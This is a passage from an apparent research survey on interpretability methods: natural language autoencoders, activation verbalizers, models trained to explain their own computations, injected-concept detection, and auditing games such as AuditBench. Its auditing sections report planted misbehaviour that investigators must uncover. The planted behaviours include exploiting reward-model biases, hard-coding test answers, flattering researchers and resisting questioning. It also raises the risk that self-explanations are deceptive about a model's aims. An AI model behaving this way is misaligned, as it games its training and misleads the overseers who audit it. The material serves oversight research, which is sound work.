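The rewritten text produces exactly the same reconstruction but will mislead a person who reads it. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean. The proof doesn't show that real NLAs develop such codes, and Denamganaï notes that better reconstruction may still come with more useful explanations in practice.

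The explanations that real NLAs produce do depend on the warm start. Denamganaï cites a 2026 experiment that used deliberately implausible summaries in the warm start. Only 0.7% of the resulting NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for a normally trained one, yet it explained almost as much of the variance (0.68 compared with 0.70). The normal NLA's share of plausible claims had itself fallen during reinforcement learning, from 21% just after the warm start. The implausible summaries usually still quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

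The same experimenters found that training does remove useless material. When they ended every warm-start summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the verbalizer stopped producing the sentence within the first eighth of reinforcement learning. But they used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and relatively little data. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often than theirs did, though it explained less of the variance.

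In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims in the explanations from a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative, only about 2% of the changes noticeably lowered the score. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing the explanations hardly affected the score, while hiding their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to rely on the general subject. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general subject, so many of the details that the NLA got wrong were probably not in the activation.

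Dingeto found private codes in small artificial settings where the full content of each activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor depended on false wording. This dependence mostly disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor used the same text, but the dependence on true claims remained.

Codes seem to be a smaller problem in the NLAs that people use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled their explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï used the reconstructor from a Gemma NLA on explanations from a Qwen NLA, and it distinguished true descriptions from false ones no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor did. The reverse test gave mixed results. Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's with the original wording but worse with paraphrases.

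### Changing the target instead of the explainer

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. This raised the reward without making individual claims matter more, because the verbalizer learned to package its sentences differently. The fix that worked changes the target model. During training, simple linear probes read one of its layers and try to identify chosen content, such as which of 64 words occurred recently. Their loss is added to the model's normal one:

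loss = prediction loss + w × probe loss

The model thus learns to keep this content easy to read. With Pythia-160M, a new verbalizer's statements about words in the text were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. When a separately trained probe was given a true and a false statement, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model's probe. When Dingeto altered the explanations to include false words while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still succeeded 95% of the time, while the ordinary model's probe fell to chance.

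In this arrangement the verbalizer only proposes claims, and the probe's output determines which are accepted. The method covers only content chosen in advance, and the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the probes stay in place. It can't explain a finished model, because it has to change the model first. Dingeto also found that altering the layer hardly affected the model's behaviour, so the probes can verify that the model stores some information but not that it uses it.

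### The right text, but not the right details

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text is enough to identify an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. Denamganaï tested a similar distinction on nearly 100 real conversations. For each one, a language model wrote a short true description and up to eight false versions, each changing one or two claims. Another language model had to pick the true description after reading only the NLA's explanation.

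Some descriptions sound more likely than others regardless of the evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with an explanation from the wrong conversation and used that score as a baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the baseline 0.563, a gain of 12%. The table compares this with other sources of evidence.

| What the judge read | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B | Gain, Gemma 3 12B |
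|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | About 100% | About 100% |
| NLA explanation | 12% | 26% |
| Activation oracle's answer | not tested | 19% |
| Logit lens tokens | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The judge did much better when the false options described other conversations, with a score of 0.857 for Qwen. The explanations are therefore usually enough to identify the right conversation, but they're unreliable about what was said in it.

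This test is hard for the explainers. Each had a single activation from near the end of a conversation. A general-purpose probe on the same activation gained only 17%, so much of the detail may have been missing from it. The oracle also had to respond to a vague request to describe the text, using a layer that its training hadn't covered.

### Reading the model or reading its prompt

An explanation can be accurate without adding to what we know about the model. Suppose an explainer receives the model's activations for a sentence about the United States and correctly answers that the currency is the dollar. It may have read the currency from the activations, or it may have read only the country and supplied the currency itself.

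Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether explainers read the target model's knowledge, using six kinds of fact from earlier studies. Explainers trained on LatentQA's data answered 64% of the questions correctly from Llama's activations. Llama also got 64% when given only the original text and the question. For Ministral, the score was 61% from activations and 68% from the text and question alone. So a good score on such questions is not evidence that the explainer has read the target's knowledge.

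The researchers then taught the target model facts about invented people that the explainer had never encountered. When the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names, the explainer named the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and to 0% when they used made-up countries, so it seems to have guessed from the names.

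Some of these failures may have occurred because the target's activations contain little about these people. In a related test with no more than ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reverse experiment is stronger evidence that the explainer can answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the explainer but not to the target, and the explainer gave the taught answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question.

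The same question applies to NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five of their main evaluations. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to add its own inferences because it receives only one activation. But the verbalizer is still a large language model with plenty of knowledge, and its confabulations show that it adds material freely.

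Denamganaï's hint experiment is more informative, because reading the prompt isn't enough to pass it. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed Qwen's answer, and in others it pointed to the answer Qwen would have given anyway. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so sorting them requires running Qwen without the hint. The prime-number test lacked this comparison. A linear probe could find the difference in Qwen's activations, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them did little better than the baseline. An explainer that answers direct questions might do better than an unprompted NLA, since it could be asked about the hint. For now, the injected-concept test remains the best evidence that these explainers can report something the text doesn't reveal.

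### Outside explainers that start as copies

Belinda Li places predictive concept decoders at the outside end of her axis, but this is disputable because the decoder has the target's own weights plus an adapter. Both halves of an NLA also start as copies of the target. These systems count as outside explainers mainly because of their training and inputs. The decoder receives concepts from a newly trained encoder, and an NLA's verbalizer receives one activation without the computation that produced it.

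Explainers may do much better when they start as copies of the model they explain. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, explainers based on Llama correctly answered between 41% and 84% of questions about Llama's activations, depending on the kind of fact. Explainers based on Ministral, with the same kind of training, correctly answered between 0% and 20%. Llama can answer these questions equally well from the text, so the Llama-based explainers may simply be better at working out what text Llama was processing, rather than having privileged access.

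## Does a model explain itself better than an outsider can?

If copies of Llama explain Llama's activations better than copies of Ministral do, then Llama itself might be the best explainer, as Li expects. A model has direct access to its whole computation and can already use its own activations, while an outside explainer gets only what researchers pass to it and has to learn to interpret those inputs. Experiments testing whether this gives the model an advantage have so far produced conflicting results.

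### The matched test

Li calls a model introspective if it meets three conditions. Suppose a medical diagnosis model tends to adopt whatever illness the user suggests. *Self-consistency* requires the model to describe itself accurately, so it should report that the suggestion influenced its diagnosis. *Causality* requires the description and the behaviour to change together. If developers train the model to ignore suggestions, it should stop reporting their influence, and if they train it to say that it ignores suggestions, it should start ignoring them. *Privileged access* requires the model to describe itself more accurately than another model could with the same resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

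Causality is the hardest condition to meet, and Li accepts that it can't hold for every kind of change. Marks pointed out to her that training might break the mechanism that produces the self-reports.

The condition of privileged access implies a matched test. Researchers train models A and B on the same examples of how A works, then ask both new questions about A:

self-advantage = accuracy of A explaining A − accuracy of B explaining A

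Model A might explain itself better than model B does just because A is the better learner, so researchers should also have both models explain B. If each model explains itself better than the other does, general ability can't be the reason.

Since introspective methods beat extrospective ones by Li's definition, the open question is how often models pass this test, and on which questions.

The result also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Suppose A and B are asked how A would answer without a certain hint. A can compute that answer and report it, while B has to predict it. But B could also get the answer if it were allowed to run A, so Li's definition excludes this kind of self-simulation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) counts it as privileged access, because the prompt alone doesn't reveal the simulated answer. The paper sets a separate condition for computation about the model's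 own states. It also describes a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any method available to a third party that takes no more computation.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which Song and colleagues had a model write a sentence and then estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence guessed just as well, which is why a model's reports about itself need to be compared with an outsider's guesses.

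### Training models to explain their own computations

The main evidence for privileged access comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first appeared in 2025), in which Li, Guo and colleagues ran the matched test on three tasks.

In the first task, the explainer receives a direction from Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream in place of a word and describes which inputs activate it. The explainers were trained on SAE features and their published labels. A language model then judged how closely their descriptions of 1,550 held-out features matched the published labels. The researchers also tested the explainers on full activations and on differences between two activations, neither of which appeared in training. They scored these descriptions by the usual correlation between simulated and real activations. All scores are out of 100.

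| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | SAE features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
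| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The second task is to predict the result of an intervention. The researchers give the target model the text "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the answer changes, and to what. The third task uses multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer must predict how the target's answer would change without the hint. A prediction is an exact match only if both parts are right.

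| Target | Explainer | Intervention, exact match | Hint, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Each model explains itself better than the other model does, so the result isn't due to one of them being the better explainer overall. The models also need training to do this. Without it, Qwen's exact-match scores were only 5.0% and 8.9%, and it predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had balanced the data so that the answer changed in about half.

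### Similar is nearly as good as identical

In the first table, Llama-3-8B, an earlier sibling with the same architecture and very similar training, did as well as the target itself, so the results don't show that a model is its own best explainer. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned sibling scored 57.1 on SAE features, compared with 43.5 for the target's own copy and 34.5 for Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gave the sibling abilities that mattered more than a perfect match with the target.

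A model's success at explaining a target seems to depend on how similar their activations are. The 70-billion-parameter Llama uses longer vectors than the target, so it needs a learned translation between the two spaces. When the researchers trained this translation in advance to match the two models' activations, the larger model made up more than four-fifths of its deficit on SAE features and over half of it on full activations. An outsider with a good translation can therefore recover much of the advantage that looks like privileged access.

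Qwen's score of 21.1 on full activations has a similar explanation, since Qwen had apparently not learned to read this kind of vector. It scored far below the 38.9 from looking up the most similar training feature, and also below the 43.3 of a Llama that had no training, though that figure takes the best of five attempts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well Qwen would explain Llama if it could read these vectors.

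In the intervention task, much of Qwen's advantage over Llama doesn't come from reading activations. When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted activation, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own results exactly. Llama predicted 54.1% of them with the activation, so more than half of Qwen's lead remained. Presumably, Qwen's predictions reflect how it tends to complete such sentences.

A model can do the hint task by simulating itself. The task's largest gap is 25 points, between Qwen explaining itself and Llama explaining Qwen. To predict the answer without the hint, Qwen only has to answer the question while ignoring the hint, whereas Llama has to guess what Qwen would say. Llama wasn't allowed to run Qwen, so the self-explainer faced an easier test than Li's definition requires.

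The self-explainer also differs from the target, because Li and colleagues keep the target fixed and train a copy to answer questions about it. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

Finally, the reference answers in the first task come from SAEs and automated labelling, so the model learns to reproduce an outside tool's account of it. Some of those labels are bad. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero and blamed the explainer for only about 28. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts, but the published label was about technical terms and algorithms. The explainer can thus improve on its training labels, but they describe only when a feature is active, so learning to write them doesn't teach the model to report how it uses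 the feature.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses in hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own responses better than other models trained on the same behaviour did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. But they found no such ability on more complex tasks or on tasks unlike those in training.

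In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald object that a model may predict itself best merely because other models differ from it in training data or design. They found that models predict similar models better, but that a model has no advantage beyond that when predicting itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but he doesn't think it shows any awareness of their own processing.

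In most work on this subject, researchers plant a hint in the prompt so that they know the likely cause of the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE to find causes that nobody planted. A language model searches real conversations for odd behaviour, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to see what makes the behaviour disappear. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30. Each experiment provides a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

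In one experiment, copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and separate copies of both were trained on questions about Llama. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. All four trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts but had no training on either model's behaviour.

This result conflicts with the hint experiment by Li and colleagues, which used the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found none when they tested hints with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Alternatively, a model may have to learn what the target generally does before it can learn to use any private information, and that first step takes more data when the questions are so varied.

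The tasks also differ in how useful self-simulation is. In the hint experiment, the target answers with a single letter, which the explainer can work out as it replies. In CHIVE, the behaviour is usually a feature of a long response, and the model has to say yes or no at once, without first writing the response it would have given to the edited prompt. The outsider in CHIVE also reads the target's actual response. The advantage seen in the hint experiment disappeared under these conditions, as we would expect if it came mostly from self-simulation.

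Self-explanation training can be useful without privileged access. After training only on CHIVE's questions, Qwen was much better at judging whether a user's opinion had changed its verdict on a moral dispute from Reddit. Before training, it answered yes every time. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. Opus, the outside model, answered yes in 67% and 12%. But Opus was clearly better at judging whether a hint had changed Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. It answered yes in 75% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and 10% of those where it hadn't, compared with 83% and 53% for trained Qwen.

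Training models to explain the causes in their own words worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to other models and had them predict the effects of edits. Weak predictors did better with the explanations, but strong ones did worse, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

Another comparison favours self-explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaces a model's explanation with one from a different model that gave the same answer, and tests which helps more in predicting the first model's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more in every model family. Some of this advantage may come from the private reasoning that certain models write before answering, but Gemma 3, which writes none, also had an advantage. However, the other models had not been trained on the model they were explaining, so they were weaker outsiders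 than those in a matched test.

### Explanations that keep up with the model

In self-explanation training, the labels describe the model as it was before training. Training changes the model, so it may learn to describe its earlier self instead of its current one. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this doesn't have to happen.

Suppose Qwen3-8B originally answers A with a hint and B without it, and is trained to report that removing the hint changes its answer from A to B. After training, it answers B in both cases. It will still report that the answer changes if it has merely memorised the old description, but will report that the answer stays at B if its explanations follow its behaviour.

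Guo and colleagues trained with the loss

loss = −log p(explanation | question) + λ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where the second term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. They then looked at cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. The model's explanation fitted its new behaviour rather than its old one in 79% of these cases for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the second term, the effect reversed. Behaviour then drifted so far that the labels no longer resembled it, and the model described its old behaviour better than its new one.

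The training explanations could even come from another model. Llama's explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, yet a Qwen trained entirely on Llama's explanations still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's. Training on Llama's explanations instead of its own did lower its accuracy from 88% to 69%.

In another control, which comes close to the matched test, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the drifted model's behaviour and on explanations of it. The copy explained the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the drifted model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. This gap is harder to attribute to general similarity than Qwen's advantage over Llama, because the copy started from the same weights as the drifted model and learned to imitate it.

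Guo and colleagues copied activations between prompts at many layers and tokens, and measured each change's effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second loss term. The model seems to produce its explanation partly with the same computation that produces its answer.

This looks like self-simulation again, but here it has a practical benefit. If a model explains a decision by partly rerunning it, the explanation will change when the decision does. For instance, after learning fixed answers to nonsense questions, a model could explain how a hint affected those answers 90.5% of the time, though it had never received explanations for them. Developers could use this to notice unintended effects of later training without collecting new labels, which Li's essay lists as an open problem.

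The evidence covers one kind of hint or role description at a time. The method also needs a model that changes its answer only some of the time, because a model that always refuses harmful requests can score perfectly by always predicting that it would refuse. Guo and colleagues also report a learning-rate experiment that doesn't fit their account of when coupling appears.

### Explaining without changing the weights

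A trained copy always differs somewhat from its target. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoid this by leaving the whole model frozen. They insert a vector h from the model into a prompt that asks for its meaning, but first pass it through a small adapter:

f(h) = αh + b

The number α rescales the vector, and b shifts it toward a region the model can interpret as a word. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter has 4,097 trainable parameters. The researchers trained these adapters on vector-label pairs from either SAEs or prompts about Wikipedia topics.

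On Llama-3.3-70B, texts written to fit this adapter's labels activated the right SAE feature 67% of the time. A larger adapter, which can also treat some directions differently from others, reached 70%. The labels used in training reached 50%, but each method had six attempts, and the training labels had to use the same wording each time. Adding five paraphrases raised their score to 60%, which is the fairer comparison. In one hand-picked case, the training label described only the assistant having to complete a code snippet, and it scored 2%. With the larger adapter, the model produced descriptions of event-handling code that scored between 98% and 100%.

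The adapter's shift b accounts for about 85% of the improvement in loss on features held out from training. The shift is the same for every vector, so it can't contain information about a particular feature. When the researchers applied the adapter to a vector of zeros, the model wrote a generic description in the style of the training labels. Much of what the adapter learns is therefore how to prompt the model for a description, which the model produces using abilities it already had.

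The adapters can also recover something that the model never wrote. Llama completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. Across 500 such prompts, the adapter's descriptions included the unstated name in 91% of cases, compared with 56% without an adapter. Each method produced ten descriptions for every layer and token, and one correct description was enough to count as a success. Where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the right name, so a user who didn't already know it might not pick it out. The model could also have found only *The Republic* in an activation and supplied Plato from its general knowledge.

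Simple linear probes, which are outside tools, found the missing link in 85.6% of cases. Pepper and colleagues showed that a model needs very little help to describe its activations. But they didn't train another language model on the same vectors, so their results can't show whether the original model describes them better than a comparable outsider would.

### Can a model notice an injected concept?

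All these methods ask a model about its features or its answers, while Lindsey tested whether a model can notice a change inside itself. He added a vector for a concept to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt doesn't mention the concept, so the model can't get the answer from the prompt. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

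Injecting a vector for "bread" might make a model write about bread without the model detecting anything unusual. Researchers call this causal bypassing. It is less of a concern when a model is asked whether an injection took place, because a bread vector has no obvious connection to the idea of injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes detection to features that respond early to the injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. Identifying the concept involves a separate mechanism, and models often detect that something is wrong but make up what it is.

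The injection might also make the model more likely to say yes. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because the injection itself would cause the bias. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests for it by asking questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" during an injection, and concludes that yes-or-no detection isn't a reliable measure in small models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a manipulation of their input, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an internal anomaly still counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer.

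Even if the reply is right, an outsider may be better at the task. Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoder named injected concepts much more often than Llama did when asked about itself. The test isn't matched, because the decoder was trained to read activations and Llama wasn't trained to report them, but it is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between a decoder and an ordinary chatbot.

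In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave a model an artificial "pain" state that changed its behaviour. They could decode the state from the activations where the model forms its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Before this training, they asked the model about the state in various ways, and it reported the state more often than in control conditions in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. Information can affect what a model does and be easy for an outsider to read, yet be missing from the model's own reports.

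### Data, convenience and control

Li has other reasons for preferring introspection, and data efficiency is the best supported. When trained on 0.8% of the SAE features, Llama reached 71% of its final score in describing its own features, while Qwen, describing Llama's features, reached 35% of a lower final score. This is a considerable advantage because labels are expensive. But it probably arises because Llama doesn't have to learn another model's activation space, and using a sibling model, or a translation between the two spaces trained in advance on unlabelled text, might avoid much of that learning too.

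Li also argues that users should be able to question a model within their conversation, without learning a separate tool. She worries that users would lose trust in a chatbot if it said "I think X" while a separate interpretability tool indicated that it thinks Y. But such a disagreement is worth knowing about, and removing the second source would make it harder to discover. A single interface is more convenient, and a chatbot could provide one by running an outside explainer in the background and showing its output in the same window.

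Li's argument about control goes too far. She writes that extrospective explainers can analyse a static model but "cannot directly modify the model's behavior". Yet she lists trained editors among the extrospective methods, and editors such as HyperSteer and REMEDI do modify a model's behavior. Researchers can also steer a model with SAE features.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. If developers train a model so that its behaviour also follows its descriptions of itself, a user might tell it to stop using gender in its decisions and rely on it to comply. Li concedes that users can already try this with an ordinary prompt, but expects the training to make it more reliable. Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues trained explanations to fit behaviour, so their experiments don't test whether behaviour can be trained to fit explanations.

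### The case for an outsider

An outside explainer can leave its target unchanged, which matters when the target is a finished product that developers have already tested. Training a model to explain itself can change it substantially. In Guo and colleagues' hint experiment without the second loss term, the trained model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original's only about 54% of the time. Adding the term raised this to about 86%. Karvonen and colleagues kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged with a similar penalty, so these changes may be avoidable, and frozen-model adapters avoid them altogether.

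An outsider also doesn't necessarily share the target's mistakes. Gemma misread randomNum because the function's parameter names were misleading, and those names are still in the conversation when a user asks Gemma to explain itself. Another model may read the function correctly and identify the error. This benefit is smaller if the outsider was trained similarly to the target, because it is then likely to make similar errors. This creates a trade-off, because the explainers that read Llama's activations best were also the ones most like Llama.

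A more serious problem is that a model may have an incentive to explain itself falsely. Guo and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether self-explanations stay faithful if a model learns to deceive. Such a model may accurately report its use of hints, where it has no reason to lie, but misreport its aims. Good results on hints could then lead people to trust the false reports about its aims. An SAE or a probe has no aims that would lead it to hide anything, though it can still miss what the model is doing. Li and colleagues want people to check self-explanations against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

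Running an experiment is often the most reliable way to find out what would have changed a model's answer. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and sample new responses, and doesn't need an explanation to predict the result. Explanations would be most valuable where no such experiment is available, such as when asking whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, but those are also the cases where explanations are hardest to verify.

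## Which tools help investigators find hidden behaviour?

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by choosing the hidden behaviour themselves. They train a model to behave in a particular way, such as flattering every user, and give it to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is. If a tool is useful, investigators who have it should find the behaviour more often than investigators who can only talk to the model. This kind of test is called an *auditing game*.

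Planting a behaviour in a model provides only partial ground truth. The organisers know what they trained the model to do, but not everything else it does, so an investigator who finds a real flaw left over from the original model gets no credit. The organisers also don't know how the model's activations produce the planted behaviour.

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, while behaviours that emerge in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Karvonen and colleagues describe a simple way to find a model's secret word. The investigator checks which concepts are active just before the model replies and picks out any that the conversation never mentioned.

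### One motive behind dozens of habits

The best-known game used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers at Anthropic trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them. To win, investigators had to discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

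Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams succeeded in the original game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Some teams used SAEs, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools helped in these experiments by leading investigators to the training data responsible. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with language-model agents. These agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text that didn't include the Oxford documents. The SAE may have done little more than help the agents search those documents.

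Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with an SAE and an NLA trained only on general text. Their investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. Without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found explanations that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for what the habits had in common.

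The NLA had some advantages that an auditor might lack. It started as a copy of the target model, so it had already been trained on the Oxford documents. It also read a layer where earlier research had found a relevant feature. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but favours tools that produce such evidence.

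The NLA also didn't help agents find more of the individual habits. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the Oxford documents, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they mostly searched that later data.

### AuditBench

AuditBench extends the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Within each half, some models resist questioning more strongly than others.

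The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. At the end it lists ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools also used only text from the target model. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of replying as an assistant. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the target's reply. None of these tools helped when the agent had to write its own prompts. When a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

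Five tools read or changed activations. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the less resistant models trained on documents, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the more resistant models. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with an SAE, whose active features included AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with the best prompting tools.

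Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. Other tools created false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Agents that received summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, tended to investigate whatever the summaries mentioned, and succeeded in 30.9% of runs.

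The scoring hides much of this problem, because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure how often a tool would make a harmless model look suspicious.

The strong results from prompting support a concern that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. Many tests don't check whether prompting alone could reveal the behaviour, so a tool that seems to find information inside the model may only be prompting the model to reveal the behaviour in its answers.

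### Introspection adapters

An introspection adapter gets the model to talk on purpose. Shenoy and colleagues start from one base model, M, and fine-tune many copies of it, each with a known behaviour. One copy, for instance, plays a car mechanic who plays down safety problems. The fine-tuning of copy i produces a small set of weight changes, Δᵢ. The researchers then train a single further adapter, A, on all the copies:

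loss = −log p(description of behaviour i | question; M + Δᵢ + A)

The question is general, such as whether the model has any unusual habits. Only the adapter, A, changes during training. Because the same A has to work with every copy, it has to get the answer from whichever copy it is attached to and can't just learn one answer. If this succeeds, A should also work on a new fine-tuned version of M whose behaviour nobody has described.

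Shenoy and colleagues made 682 copies in eight categories, including harmful roles, harmless roles and behaviours that appear only after a trigger. In a second stage, a language model scored the adapter's reports on copies held back from the first stage. The researchers then trained the adapter further to favour accurate reports over less accurate ones, to discourage it from inventing behaviours.

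The idea builds on Diff Interpretation Tuning, from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). That method trains an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. This is the reverse of what a weight editor such as MEND does, which is to turn a request into a weight change. The adapters worked on new models similar to those used in training, but not on other kinds of behaviour. With an adapter, a model could name a topic hidden behind a trigger phrase but not the phrase itself. Shenoy and colleagues credit their better results mainly to larger models, and also to more varied training and the second stage.

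On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that works on activations. But AuditBench's own figure for text completion is 58.0%, so the adapter's lead over prompting may be only one percentage point. The adapter correctly described the hidden behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

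The researchers also tried three kinds of model very different from those in training:

- Nine models answered harmful requests when the requests were encrypted. A program that summarised the adapter's reports into five guesses was right in 57.8% of runs. The reports described the willingness to answer but never mentioned the encryption.
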